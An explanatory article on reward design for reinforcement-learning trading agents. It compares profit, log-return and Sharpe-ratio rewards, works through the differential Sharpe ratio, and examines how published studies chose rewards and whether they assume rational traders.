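# Reward design in reinforcement-learning trading: Sharpe ratio, cumulative return and the rational-trader assumption

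## How a trading agent is rewarded, and what "rational trader" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent repeatedly takes an action and receives a number, called a reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to make its total reward as large as possible. In trading, the actions are purchases and sales, and the designer usually computes the reward from the profit or loss that follows. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025), a review of 167 articles, traces the approach to work that John Moody and Matthew Saffell published in 2001.

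The choice of reward matters because the agent has no other goal. If the reward is profit alone, nothing in training discourages a reckless position that happened to make money. A fund wants a reward that produces a good trading system, while an economist may want one that describes how people trade, and a reward can suit one purpose but not the other. For example, an accurate model of human traders would include panic selling, which few funds would want in their trading systems.

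### Trading as a Markov decision process

Most of this research describes trading as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. Hoque and colleagues define the financial version by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. In the simplest case, an agent trades one stock once a day. Its state consists of its cash, the number of shares it holds and some recent prices, and its actions are to buy, sell or hold. After the agent acts, the market moves, which produces the next state, and the agent receives its reward.

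Suppose the agent has 5,000 dollars in cash and 50 shares at 100 dollars each, so its portfolio is worth 10,000 dollars. It can hold, buy ten shares or sell ten, and each trade costs 0.1% of the amount traded. The next day, the price rises to 102 dollars. The portfolio is then worth 10,100 dollars if the agent held, 10,119 dollars if it bought and 10,079 dollars if it sold. If the reward is the percentage change in portfolio value, holding earns 1.00, buying 1.19 and selling 0.79. Holding earns a reward because the price of the shares already in the portfolio changes.

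*An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (Théate and Ernst, 2020) uses this set-up of one stock plus cash, with the same 0.1% cost. The agent's action is formally a number of shares, positive to buy, negative to sell and zero to hold. In the experiments, the agent can only be fully invested in the stock or short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

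The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything from the past that helps predict what comes next. Real markets are far from meeting this assumption. Théate and Ernst point out that the agent cannot see companies' confidential information or other participants' strategies, so they give it a window of past daily prices and volumes to make up for some of what is missing.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into a trade. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

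r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally, however distant. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 trading days away has about 37% of the weight of the same reward today.

Q-learning, a common training method, estimates Q(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the new state. A profit next month can therefore gradually raise the estimated value of a purchase today.

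That process works poorly when rewards are rare. In *Sentiment and Knowledge Based Algorithmic Trading with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent could buy a stock, sell one or do nothing each day, over a training period from January 2014 to December 2017. The researchers first gave it a single reward at the end, positive for an overall gain and negative for a loss. The agent could not learn which of its trades had produced the result. They then switched to +1 for a profit and −1 for a loss on any day when it traded, with −100 for going bankrupt. The new signal was easier to learn from, but it changed the goal, because a profit of one dollar now earned the same reward as a profit of a thousand.

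### Return, risk and two streams of profit

Papers on trading agents use "return" in two ways. In finance, a return is a percentage gain or loss, while in reinforcement learning it is the discounted sum of rewards written out above. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Filos, 2018) defines both, and uses the same symbol for the percentage change in a price and for the agent's reward. The terms below distinguish the two meanings.

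The period return is the percentage change in portfolio value over one step: (new value − old value) ÷ old value. The cumulative return is the total gain or loss over a whole trading period. It equals the product of (1 + period return) across all steps, minus 1. Because returns compound, a 15% gain followed by a 15% loss leaves a portfolio 2.25% below where it started (1.15 × 0.85 = 0.9775).

Log returns avoid that problem. The log return is the natural logarithm of new value ÷ old value, and log returns over successive steps add up to the log return over the whole period. A log return of +0.15 followed by one of −0.15 brings the portfolio back to its starting value. So if the reward is the log return and γ is 1, the agent's summed reward is the logarithm of the factor by which its portfolio grew. With other rewards, or with discounting, the sum no longer equals that logarithm.

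Unlike these measures, the Sharpe ratio accounts for how much returns fluctuate. It is the average return per period above the risk-free rate (what a safe asset such as a short-term government bond would have paid), divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. William Sharpe introduced the measure in a 1966 study of mutual funds, according to his list of *Online Articles and Papers*. His 1994 revision allowed comparison with any suitable benchmark and discussed the ratio's strengths and limitations.

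A Sharpe ratio depends on the length of the period over which each return is measured, so analysts usually convert it to a yearly figure. Théate and Ernst multiply the daily ratio by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, or about 15.9. Over 252 days the average gain grows 252-fold, but the standard deviation grows only by the square root of 252, provided that one day's result is unrelated to the next. If gains tend to follow gains, the conversion overstates the ratio. Filos instead multiplies by the square root of the number of observations, so four years of daily data give twice the ratio that one year gives for the same daily performance. Comparing Sharpe ratios across papers therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

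The ratio also penalises large upward and downward swings equally, and its negative values are uninformative, according to *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts. For example, a portfolio with an average loss of 1% and a standard deviation of 2% scores −0.5, while a more volatile portfolio with the same loss and a standard deviation of 5% scores higher, at −0.2.

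Drawdown is the fall in portfolio value from its highest point so far, and the maximum drawdown is the largest such fall. If a portfolio grows from 100 to 120 dollars and then drops to 90, its drawdown is 30 dollars, or 25% of the peak. Some authors measure the drop against the starting capital instead. With the formula Filos gives, it would be 30%.

Two invented series of period returns show how much these measures can conflict. The risk-free rate is zero, and the standard deviation is the population version, which divides by the number of observations.

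| Measure | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Period returns | +2%, 0%, +2%, 0% | +6%, −4%, +6%, −4% |
| Average period return | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 1% | 5% |
| Sharpe ratio (per period) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cumulative return | about 4.0% | about 3.6% |
| Maximum drawdown | 0% | 4% |
| Discounted sum of period returns, γ = 0.99 | 3.96% | 4.04% |

Streams A and B have the same average period return, but A has a much higher Sharpe ratio. Calculating the standard deviation with n − 1, as many statistics packages do, would give ratios of 0.87 and 0.17, in the same proportion. The cumulative return is also higher for A, but by less than half a percentage point. Each pair of steps multiplies the money by 1.02 in A and by 1.06 × 0.96 = 1.0176 in B.

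The last row reverses the order. An agent with the period return as its reward and a discount factor of 0.99 would get a slightly higher discounted total reward from stream B, only because B's gains come before its losses and so are discounted less. B therefore has the higher return in the reinforcement-learning sense, even though its financial return is lower.

Drawdown also depends on the order of gains and losses. If B's two gains came first and its two losses last, its average, Sharpe ratio and cumulative return would stay the same, but its maximum drawdown would nearly double, to 7.8%.

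### The reward in training and the metric in evaluation

A reward shapes the policy during training, while an evaluation metric scores it afterwards, typically in a backtest, a simulation of trading on historical prices. The two can differ, so a high Sharpe ratio in a results table doesn't mean the agent was trained with the Sharpe ratio as its reward.

Théate and Ernst call maximising the Sharpe ratio the core objective of a trading strategy, but they reward their agent with the daily period return. They describe this as a relaxation of the Sharpe criterion and suggest narrowing the difference in future work. One difficulty is that a Sharpe ratio is calculated over a series of returns, while an agent learns best from a reward at every step. Some researchers therefore use the differential Sharpe ratio, a per-step reward that approximates how much the latest period return changes a running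 Sharpe ratio.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading*, show how the mismatch can affect a ranking. They trained three agents on the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index, each with a different learning algorithm (PPO, A2C and DDPG). The reward for all three was the change in portfolio value after costs. Every three months, they selected the agent with the highest Sharpe ratio over the latest quarter to trade for the next. They called this combination the ensemble.

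From January 2016 to May 2020 the ensemble had a Sharpe ratio of 1.30, against 1.10 for the PPO agent alone, and a maximum drawdown of 9.7%, against 23.7%. But PPO had a higher cumulative return, 83.0% against 70.4%, so it did better than the ensemble on what the agents had learned to maximise. The ensemble's higher Sharpe ratio came at least partly from the quarterly selection, which is not part of the reward. In four of the eighteen quarters, all three agents had negative Sharpe ratios at the time of selection, so the rule ranked them by values that CFA Institute calls uninformative.

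The researchers also designed a rule that made the agents sell everything when an index of market turbulence passed a threshold, and stop buying until it fell back. Yang and colleagues credit this rule with getting the agents through the crash of March 2020. The rule is a sensible precaution, but the agents did not learn it, so the backtest gives rather little evidence of how well profit works as a reward by itself.

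### Three meanings of the rational-agent assumption

*Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) describes earlier work as mostly optimising Sharpe ratios or maximising cumulative returns, "typically assuming rational agents". "Rational agents" could mean the learning program, the person behind it or everyone else in the market, and these are very different assumptions.

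Applied to the program, "rational" means only that the agent's choices fit together, as if they served one fixed set of preferences. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler explain in *Rationality of Belief* that economic theory defines both rational preferences and rational beliefs by internal consistency alone, which leaves room for very strange ones. A reinforcement-learning agent comes close to meeting this standard because its training pushes every choice towards one numerical goal, and it falls short only to the extent that training is imperfect. The goal could be anything, so an agent rewarded for losses would be just as consistent as one rewarded for profits. Knowing that the program is rational in this sense is therefore almost no help in judging whether it trades well or resembles a human trader.

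The rational-trader assumption has more content when it is about the person the agent serves or imitates. By picking a reward, a designer assumes that this person has a certain attitude to risk. Filos gives a simple version from portfolio theory, in which the investor maximises the expected return minus α times the variance. At α = 0 the investor cares only about expected return, and as α grows without limit the investor takes the least risky portfolio available. Théate and Ernst likewise say that the balance between profit and risk depends on the trader's willingness to take extra risk, but they set one objective, the Sharpe ratio, for everyone.

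A trading agent that manages someone's savings needs a reward that matches what the saver wants, which the saver's past trades may not reliably show. If the agent is meant to imitate a trader, its reward has to reproduce what the trader does, including mistakes. Standard finance theory doesn't separate what investors want from what they do, because it assumes they maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utility assigned to each outcome. If people did trade that way, the same reward could serve both purposes.

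Lastly, the assumption can concern the other traders in the market. In *The End of Behavioral Finance*, the economist Richard Thaler describes a common defence of traditional theory. Its supporters admit that many people make bad decisions, but argue that this does no harm as long as the "marginal investor", the one making the investment decision at hand, is rational. Thaler says economists have passed this argument down orally, often crediting it to Milton Friedman.

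A trading agent's designer has reason to hope that this defence is partly wrong. If rational investors had already built all the information in past prices into today's price, an agent could learn little from past prices that would earn it more than a fair return for its risk. Hoque and colleagues justify adaptive agents partly by evidence that market efficiency varies over time, which leaves temporary opportunities to exploit. Backtests don't require other traders to be rational. Théate and Ernst, like Yang and colleagues, replay historical prices and assume that the agent's orders would not have moved them, which requires that other traders not react to the agent. This is plausible for small trades in heavily traded stocks.

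## Which rewards published studies have used

*The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024) surveyed 167 publications from 1996 to 2022 and found that profit-based rewards were the most common, followed by risk-adjusted measures such as the Sharpe ratio. The survey gives examples of both but no totals, so the size of the gap is unclear.

An appendix table comes closer to a count. It covers the fifteen papers in the survey that had the most citations in October 2022, and their rewards break down as follows:

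| Reward | Papers |
|---|---|
| Profit only | 8 |
| Profit and a performance ratio, such as the Sharpe ratio | 3 |
| Profit and another kind of reward | 1 |
| Performance ratio only | 1 |
| Utility function | 1 |
| Another kind of reward only | 1 |

Twelve of the fifteen papers use profit as a reward and four use a performance ratio. John Moody and colleagues wrote three of those four. Eight of the fifteen (53%) predate 2016, compared with 27.5% of all 167 papers in the survey, because older papers have had more time to collect citations. The papers also define profit differently. Three of the fifteen ignore transaction costs, which leaves their agents with little reason to avoid frequent trading.

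A survey by Pippas and colleagues names four studies as examples of risk-adjusted rewards. At least one is misclassified, because Théate and Ernst name the Sharpe ratio as their objective but train on the daily period return. Sorting papers by their stated objective will therefore overstate how many agents have trained on the Sharpe ratio. The survey also says that Yang and colleagues included an index of market turbulence in their reward, but they used the index only to trigger a separate selling rule.

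Hoque and colleagues' review gives a general formula for the reward but does not count how often studies used each one. The formula is a weighted sum that adds terms for return and regulatory compliance and subtracts terms for risk and trading costs. The review also describes the reward in portfolio management as a risk-adjusted return, but among the fifteen most-cited papers, only one portfolio-management study, by Almahdi and Yang, used a performance ratio.

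Hoque and colleagues compared agents' performance under a plain return reward and under a "shaped" reward, one modified to guide learning. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because a p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that two groups perform equally, and the researchers validated their analysis on synthetic data they had designed to reproduce patterns in the literature. They also wrongly report that Théate and Ernst traded currencies with the soft actor-critic algorithm, when the two traded stocks with a version of Q-learning.

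### How the choice of reward developed

The earliest study in the survey by Pippas and colleagues is Neuneier's, from 1996. Its agent kept its money in either German marks or US dollars, and observed the exchange rate, its wealth and the currency it held. The reward was based on profit, minus transaction costs when the agent moved from marks into dollars. Pippas and colleagues cite Neuneier's early work for the simplifying assumptions that the investor's trades don't affect prices, and that the investor has no aversion to risk and so invests everything.

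Between 1997 and 2001, Moody and colleagues developed a different method, recurrent reinforcement learning. It is called "recurrent" because the agent's previous position is one of its inputs, which the agent needs because its trading costs depend on how much its position changes. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each policy parameter would alter a measure of performance, then adjusts the parameters to improve that measure, without estimating the value of each action.

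The designer can choose profit, a utility function of wealth or the Sharpe ratio as the performance measure. The measure only has to be differentiable, which roughly means that it changes smoothly as the agent's positions change. Moody and colleagues introduced a differential version of the Sharpe ratio, which lets an agent learn as new data arrive and gives more weight to recent returns. Sharpe-based rewards are therefore almost as old as profit-based ones, so a lack of alternatives does not explain why profit became the most common reward.

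Profit is probably a common reward partly because of the algorithms researchers chose. Q-learning adds up rewards from individual steps, so it suits dollar profits and log returns better than the Sharpe ratio. Nearly three quarters of the publications in the survey date from 2016 or later, after researchers at DeepMind had combined Q-learning with neural networks to play Atari video games. Pippas and colleagues list 37 publications that use this combination, the deep Q-network, 36 that use ordinary Q-learning, and 31 that use Moody's method.

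In an influential 2017 study, Jiang, Xu and Liang applied deep reinforcement learning to cryptocurrency portfolios. Their agent divided its money among twelve assets every half hour, and Pippas and colleagues classify its reward as profit-based. Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2020) trained agents to trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. According to Pricope (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Algorithmic Trading*, their reward accounted for market volatility by scaling positions up in calm periods and down in turbulent ones. The reward is still based on profit, but the agent cannot earn more simply because the market has become more volatile.

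The basic reward has changed little since Neuneier. Liu He's 2026 paper, *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, starts from the change in portfolio value from one step to the next. It also includes variants that divide gains by the initial balance or subtract a volatility penalty.

### Rewards beyond profit and the Sharpe ratio

Researchers have also tried many less common rewards, which Pippas and colleagues group into families. The risk-adjusted family includes rewards other than the Sharpe ratio. Wu and colleagues (2020) used the Sortino ratio, a version of the Sharpe ratio that counts only downward swings as risk. Jin and El-Saawy combined the return and its standard deviation in one reward, and Li and Chan did something similar with GARCH, a statistical model of how volatility changes over time.

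Lin and Beling used a sparse reward, which is zero on most steps, to train an agent in order execution, the task of carrying out a large purchase or sale in smaller pieces. The reward depended on how the agent's performance compared with the average market price over the same period. Sparse rewards can describe a task accurately, but they are hard to learn from.

Conditional rewards depend on whether the state or the action meets some condition. Carta and colleagues gave their agent a reward of zero whenever it stayed out of the market. Lucarelli and colleagues sorted Sharpe ratios into ranges and raised or lowered the reward according to the range. Pippas and colleagues explain that conditional rewards can limit extreme values, which makes sense in a market where one unusual day could otherwise dominate training. However, two results in the same range may earn the same reward even if one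 is clearly better.

Utility-based rewards use a function that assigns a value to each financial outcome. Dempster and Leemans introduced them to this literature with a currency-trading system whose utility depended on five parameters. Hens and Wöhrmann later used a utility function to divide money between bonds and stock indices. Designers who use this approach must specify an attitude to risk, which those who reward profit can leave unstated.

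A composite reward adds up several signals. Chan and Shelton developed the first one in the survey for a market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. A market maker with a large inventory can lose heavily if the price falls, so Chan and Shelton combined changes in profit with the level of inventory. Tsantekidis and colleagues combined profit and loss, trading fees and a measure of how closely the agent tracked the asset's price. Koratamaddi and colleagues added market sentiment to the change in portfolio value.

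These families overlap. The conditional reward of Lucarelli and colleagues is built on the Sharpe ratio, and Jin and El-Saawy's risk-adjusted reward has two components, like a composite reward. Pippas and colleagues call Neuneier's reward conditional in their text but list it as profit-based in their table. A full count by family would therefore depend heavily on how one classified such cases.

A few researchers have used rewards that refer to other traders. Ding and colleagues designed three rewards. The first rewarded an agent for doing well on historical data, the second for being similar to an investor, and the third for approximating the revenue curve of a public investor. The last two come closer than most rewards to describing how somebody trades, but Pippas and colleagues present such imitation mainly as a way to replicate successful strategies, which is different from modelling an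 ordinary investor who makes mistakes.

### Why researchers chose their rewards

One argument for reinforcement learning is that it lets a designer train a model on the financial goal. Before it became popular, researchers usually trained a model to forecast prices and then turned the forecasts into trades. Pippas and colleagues point out that the model with the smallest forecasting error doesn't necessarily make the best trades. For example, a forecast that is off by a few cents can still correctly predict whether the price will rise or fall, while one that is off by only a cent can get the direction wrong.

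This argument supports training on a financial measure, but not on any particular one. Théate and Ernst give fairly practical reasons for using the daily period return. They call it a natural choice because positive returns are evidence of a profitable strategy. It also doesn't depend on how many shares the agent owns, and it provides a reward every day, which avoids the difficulties of sparse rewards. None of these reasons concerns risk, though they argue in the same paper that profit is necessary but not sufficient for a good strategy.

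The choice of reward can depend on which one the agent is able to learn from. Pricope describes a study in which Azhikodan and colleagues tried three rewards for a stock-trading agent. The first was the difference between the value of the agent's assets and the value of an unchanged holding, and the second was the difference between the selling price and the purchase price. The agent failed to learn from either, but it did learn from the third, which indicated only whether an action was profitable and not how much money it made or lost.

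Other researchers choose a reward because they want the agent to consider risk. Pricope is particularly critical of a 2019 study by Chen and Gao, whose agent could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Its reward was the next day's change in the share price, adjusted for the action it took. Pricope calls this reward "really weak" because it ignores risk, and suggests the Sharpe ratio as a quick fix. He is more positive about log returns, which Huang used in a 2018 study of currency trading, because they put gains and losses on a common scale, but he notes that they don't specifically address risk either. Wu and colleagues preferred the Sortino ratio because they expected it to work better in volatile markets.

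Xu, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading*, also chose a risk-adjusted reward for their agent, which traded Chinese stock-index futures minute by minute. They first define the agent's profit after fees and slippage (the gap between the price a trader expects and the price the trader gets), then replace it with the Sharpe ratio "to address the inefficiency" of profit as a reward. They don't explain this inefficiency, and their definition of the reward doesn't specify how many minutes of returns go into each ratio. Another team would have to guess that number to reproduce the reward, and the guess could matter because a ratio over ten minutes describes a very different kind of risk from a ratio over a month.

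Two other surveys disagree about the role of risk. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading* (2021) makes risk part of the overall objective, which it defines as maximising "long-term profit under certain risk tolerance". *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, a critical survey, treats risk measures as needed only "to feed the agents with helpful reward functions". The first view better fits a system that manages somebody's money, but it leaves open whose risk tolerance the designer should use. Neither a plain profit reward nor the standard Sharpe ratio has a parameter for risk tolerance.

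These reasons are mostly about engineering or professional practice. Pippas and colleagues say that rewards with a risk penalty better reflect portfolio managers' priorities, which is plausible. But that claim is about what professionals aim for, and showing that they behave accordingly would require evidence from actual trades.

### Do these studies assume rational traders?

In *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, Liu He bases the claim about the rewards and rational agents used in earlier work on two citations, neither of which fits well. The paper cites Pricope's review for the Sharpe ratio and Xu and colleagues for cumulative returns.

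Xu and colleagues rejected profit as a reward in favour of the Sharpe ratio, and used cumulative return only as one of four evaluation metrics. Pricope mostly describes agents that learned from price changes, log returns or other forms of profit. Of the rewards in the review, the Sortino ratio used by Wu and colleagues is the closest to the Sharpe ratio. Pricope mentions a 2019 study by Lim, Zohren and Roberts that optimised the Sharpe ratio directly, but leaves it out of the review, partly because its training method differs from standard reinforcement learning.

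Liu He's general description is still reasonably accurate. The survey by Pippas and colleagues supports the view that profit and risk-adjusted ratios are the two most common kinds of reward. The description omits utility-based and composite rewards, but the word "primarily" would allow for them.

The second half of the claim, about rational agents, has less support. Neither Pricope nor Xu and colleagues state that they assume rational agents, and both suggest that human traders often behave irrationally, which they treat as a reason to automate. Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that quantitative trading reduces reliance on personal discretion and helps to "mitigate illogical decision-making". Pricope cites research by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, who found that many individual investors hold poorly diversified portfolios and trade actively to their own detriment. Pricope concludes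 that deep reinforcement learning would probably do better than an average trader.

Pricope also does not assume that rational traders have already removed every predictable pattern from prices. Pricope disputes earlier research that claimed nobody can predict the market, and suggests in the review that patterns over minutes or hours come from simple rule-based trading programs, which a more capable agent could exploit. Xu and colleagues also attribute some of the noise in prices to "diverse trading behaviors".

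In Xu and colleagues' paper, the agent learns both from its reward and by imitating an idealised expert, who always buys at the lowest price of the day and bets on a fall at the highest. No real trader could follow this rule, because nobody knows until the end of the day which prices were the lowest and highest. The expert has perfect foresight, whereas a rational trader only has to make good use of the information available at the time.

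A reward can still imply something about the trader's preferences that the authors don't state. Liu He describes the baseline agent in the experiments as having a "standard rational reward structure", which means that a dollar lost counts exactly as much as a dollar gained. But the paper's introduction defines rational agents as people who maximise expected utility, and such people can dislike risk. The baseline is therefore a special case of a rational agent, one with no aversion to risk in dollar terms. This is close to the assumption that Pippas and colleagues attribute to Neuneier.

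Even that assumption is only about what the agent should pursue, not how people trade. Liu He's criticism would be stronger against a study that used the same agent to represent human traders, because the reward would then be a claim about what those traders want.

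## How profit and Sharpe rewards are computed at each step

A profit reward depends only on the change in a portfolio's value over one step, but a Sharpe ratio can be calculated only from a series of period returns. Using it as a reward at each step therefore requires either an approximation or extra bookkeeping.

### Profit, wealth and trading costs

Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, give one formula for a trader who always deals in the same number of shares and another for a trader who reinvests. The trader's position F is 1 when long (holding shares), 0 when out of the market and −1 when short. With a fixed number of shares μ, and ignoring interest on cash, the profit over one step is

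Rₜ = μ × [Fₜ₋₁rₜ − δ|Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁|]

where rₜ is the change in the share price, Fₜ₋₁ is the trader's position while the price moved, Fₜ is the new position and δ is the cost of trading one share. Total profit is the sum of these amounts.

Suppose a trader is long 50 shares, the price rises by 2 dollars and trading costs 10 cents a share. If the trader then sells everything, the profit for the step is 50 × (2 − 0.10) = 95 dollars. Switching from long to short instead changes the position F by 2, so the trading cost doubles and the profit is 90 dollars.

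This additive version suits small futures accounts and standard currency contracts, where the size of a trade doesn't grow with the account. A trader who reinvests everything needs a product instead:

W_T = W₀ × (1 + R₁) × (1 + R₂) × … × (1 + R_T)

1 + Rₜ = [1 + (1 − Fₜ₋₁)r_f + Fₜ₋₁rₜ] × [1 − δ|Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁|]

W₀ is the starting wealth, W_T is the wealth after T steps, rₜ is the percentage change in the price, r_f is the risk-free rate, and δ is the trading cost as a fraction of the amount traded. F is 0 or 1 because this version excludes short sales and borrowing. Rₜ is now the period return after costs. If a fully invested trader gains 2% and then sells everything at a cost of 0.5%, wealth grows by a factor of 1.02 × 0.995 = 1.0149, so the period return is 1.49%.

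### Log returns and final wealth

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(W_T / W₀) = ln(1 + R₁) + ln(1 + R₂) + … + ln(1 + R_T)

Log rewards add up to final log wealth minus starting log wealth, even with trading costs included, because each reward is the new log wealth minus the old and the values in between cancel. Changes in dollar wealth likewise add up to final wealth minus starting wealth.

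With a discount factor γ below 1, the discounted sum of log rewards instead equals a weighted average of log wealth on every day of the period, minus its starting value. Over 252 trading days with γ = 0.99, final wealth gets only about 8% of the weight, and wealth on earlier days gets the rest. An agent meant to maximise wealth at the end of the year therefore learns mostly to increase its wealth earlier in the year.

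Even without discounting, the agent maximises expected log wealth rather than expected wealth, which implies some risk aversion.

### Why the Sharpe ratio does not split into steps

With a risk-free rate of zero, a trader who makes 1% in one period and 2% in the next has a Sharpe ratio of 3.0, while a trader who loses 1% and then makes 2% has a ratio of 0.33. If both then make 3%, the first trader's ratio falls to 2.45, because the gain increases the spread of returns proportionally more than the average, and the second trader's ratio rises to 0.78. The same 3% return changes the first ratio by −0.55 and the second by +0.45, so rewards that depend only on the latest period's return cannot add up to the Sharpe ratio.

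The Sharpe ratio is hard to optimize with dynamic programming, the family of methods behind Q-learning. These methods treat the value of a decision as the sum of the immediate reward and the best value achievable afterwards. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) point out in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that the Sharpe ratio can't be split this way, for two reasons. A ratio isn't a sum, even when its numerator and denominator are. The variance alone would also prevent the split, because each reward's contribution depends on its distance from an average that includes all the other rewards.

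### The differential Sharpe ratio

Moody and colleagues got around this with the differential Sharpe ratio. Its derivation starts with two exponential moving averages, A for the period return R and B for its square:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁)

Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁)

The decay rate η is a small number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each new observation moves the averages. Since the variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, the running Sharpe ratio is

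S = A / (B − A²)^(1/2)

Moody and Saffell leave out the risk-free rate to keep the algebra short. Putting it back only requires subtracting it from each R first.

If η were zero, the new return would have no effect and S would stay where it was. For a small η, the change in S is approximately η times the slope of S with respect to η, measured at η = 0. That slope is the differential Sharpe ratio, D. To find it, note that as η increases from zero, A changes at the rate R − A and B at the rate R² − B, so the variance B − A² changes at the rate (R² − B) − 2A(R − A). The usual rule for differentiating a quotient then gives

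D = (R − A) / (B − A²)^(1/2) − A[(R² − B) − 2A(R − A)] / [2(B − A²)^(3/2)]

Over a common denominator, the two terms containing A²(R − A) cancel, which leaves

D = [B(R − A) − A(R² − B)/2] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

with A and B taken from the previous step. The first term in the numerator is positive when the latest return beats the running average. When A is positive, the second term lowers D if the squared return is above its own running average, so a very large gain can earn less than a moderate one.

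Suppose the average daily return so far is 0.1% (A = 0.001), the average squared return is 0.0002, and the portfolio gains 1% today (R = 0.01). The calculation runs as follows:

- B(R − A) = 0.0002 × 0.009 = 0.0000018
- A(R² − B)/2 = 0.001 × (0.0001 − 0.0002)/2 = −0.00000005
- (B − A²)^(3/2) = 0.000199^(3/2) ≈ 0.00000281
- D ≈ 0.00000185 / 0.00000281 ≈ 0.66

The running Sharpe ratio before this gain was about 0.071 per day, or 1.1 annualized. With η = 1/252, the first-order approximation gives a rise of 0.66/252, or 0.00262. Recalculating the ratio exactly from the updated averages also gives a rise of 0.00262, so the approximation is nearly exact over a single step when the decay rate is this small. At η = 0.1, the approximate rise is 0.066 and the exact rise is 0.068.

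Saffell (2005), in *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, a doctoral thesis that Moody supervised, lists the practical advantages. The program stores only A and B instead of the whole trading history, and each update takes a few multiplications. It is also easy to calculate how D responds to a slightly higher or lower period return:

dD/dR = (B − AR) / (B − A²)^(3/2)

In the example this slope is about 68, so an extra tenth of a percentage point of return would raise D by about 0.07. Recurrent reinforcement learning uses the slope to adjust the policy after every step. The method treats the old A and B as constants and ignores how today's trade affects the scoring of later returns. Saffell also tried training on discounted future rewards and found little advantage.

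### What the approximation loses

The sum of D over an episode differs from that episode's Sharpe ratio in both scale and weighting. In the example, a single day's D is nine times the daily Sharpe ratio. Multiplying the sum by η fixes the scale, but the result approximates the total change in the running ratio, which gives recent returns more weight than old ones, while an ordinary Sharpe ratio weights every period's return equally.

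Once A and B have settled near their long-run values for a fixed policy, D averages roughly zero, whether the policy's Sharpe ratio is 0.5 or 2. This is because R is above A about as much as it is below it, and the same goes for R² and B. The better policy gets its higher total reward mostly while the running ratio is still rising. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) argues more generally that training on the differential version introduces an inconsistency with the true Sharpe ratio, which can lead to a worse policy.

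The decay rate η determines how quickly past returns lose weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2023) uses η ≈ 1/252 for daily data, so a return's weight halves after about 174 trading days and falls to 37% after a year. One of Saffell's simulations uses η = 0.01, which halves the weight after 69 steps. The right value depends on whether the designer wants steady performance over years, which calls for a small η, or over weeks, which calls for a large one.

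The same 1% gain also earns different rewards at different times. If the market had been calmer, with B at 0.00005 instead of 0.0002, D would have been 1.24 instead of 0.66. The state must therefore include A and B for D to be a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The state in Sood and colleagues' system contains the portfolio weights, 60 days of log returns for each asset and three measures of market volatility. It omits A and B, and 60 days of returns are not enough to reconstruct averages that depend on more than a year of data. The same trade can therefore earn different rewards in two situations that look identical to the agent.

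The starting values of A and B also affect the reward. Sood and colleagues start both at zero, so the first D is zero divided by zero and a program needs a special rule for that step. If the first two period returns are both 1%, the second D is about 8, twelve times as large as in the worked example, because the averages are still close to zero. An agent trained on many short episodes would receive these inflated rewards repeatedly. A designer can avoid this by letting the averages build up for some months before training on D.

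### Sliding windows and a single final reward

A more direct reward is the ordinary Sharpe ratio of the last n period returns, recalculated at each step. *Self-supervised Clipped-objective Reinforcement Leaning Framework for Risk-aware Portfolio Management* (2026) similarly uses the Sharpe ratio for each period as the immediate reward. Its training objective is the expected logarithm of that ratio. Since negative numbers have no real logarithm, such an objective needs a separate rule for periods that lose money.

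A sliding window makes the reward easy to interpret, but it gives credit at the wrong times. With a 20-day window, a 5% loss lowers the reward on the day it happens and usually on the next 19 days. The loss then drops out of the window and the reward jumps, whatever the agent has just done. Most daily returns count towards 20 rewards, but the return on the last day of the episode counts towards only one. The sum of these ratios is again not the Sharpe ratio of the whole episode.

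Short windows also produce extreme Sharpe ratios when returns hardly vary. Nineteen daily gains of 0.01% and one of 0.02% have a Sharpe ratio of 4.8 per day, or about 76 a year, although the total gain is only 0.2%. If all twenty gains were equal, the standard deviation would be zero and the ratio undefined. The differential version can have the same problem, but a long memory makes it less likely.

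A designer who wants the exact ratio can instead give no reward until the end of the episode, then give the Sharpe ratio of all its period returns. The undiscounted sum of rewards then equals the Sharpe ratio, but learning is harder. The stock-trading agent, for example, could not learn which trades had caused its single final reward. Five years of daily trading would provide only one reward for about 1,260 decisions.

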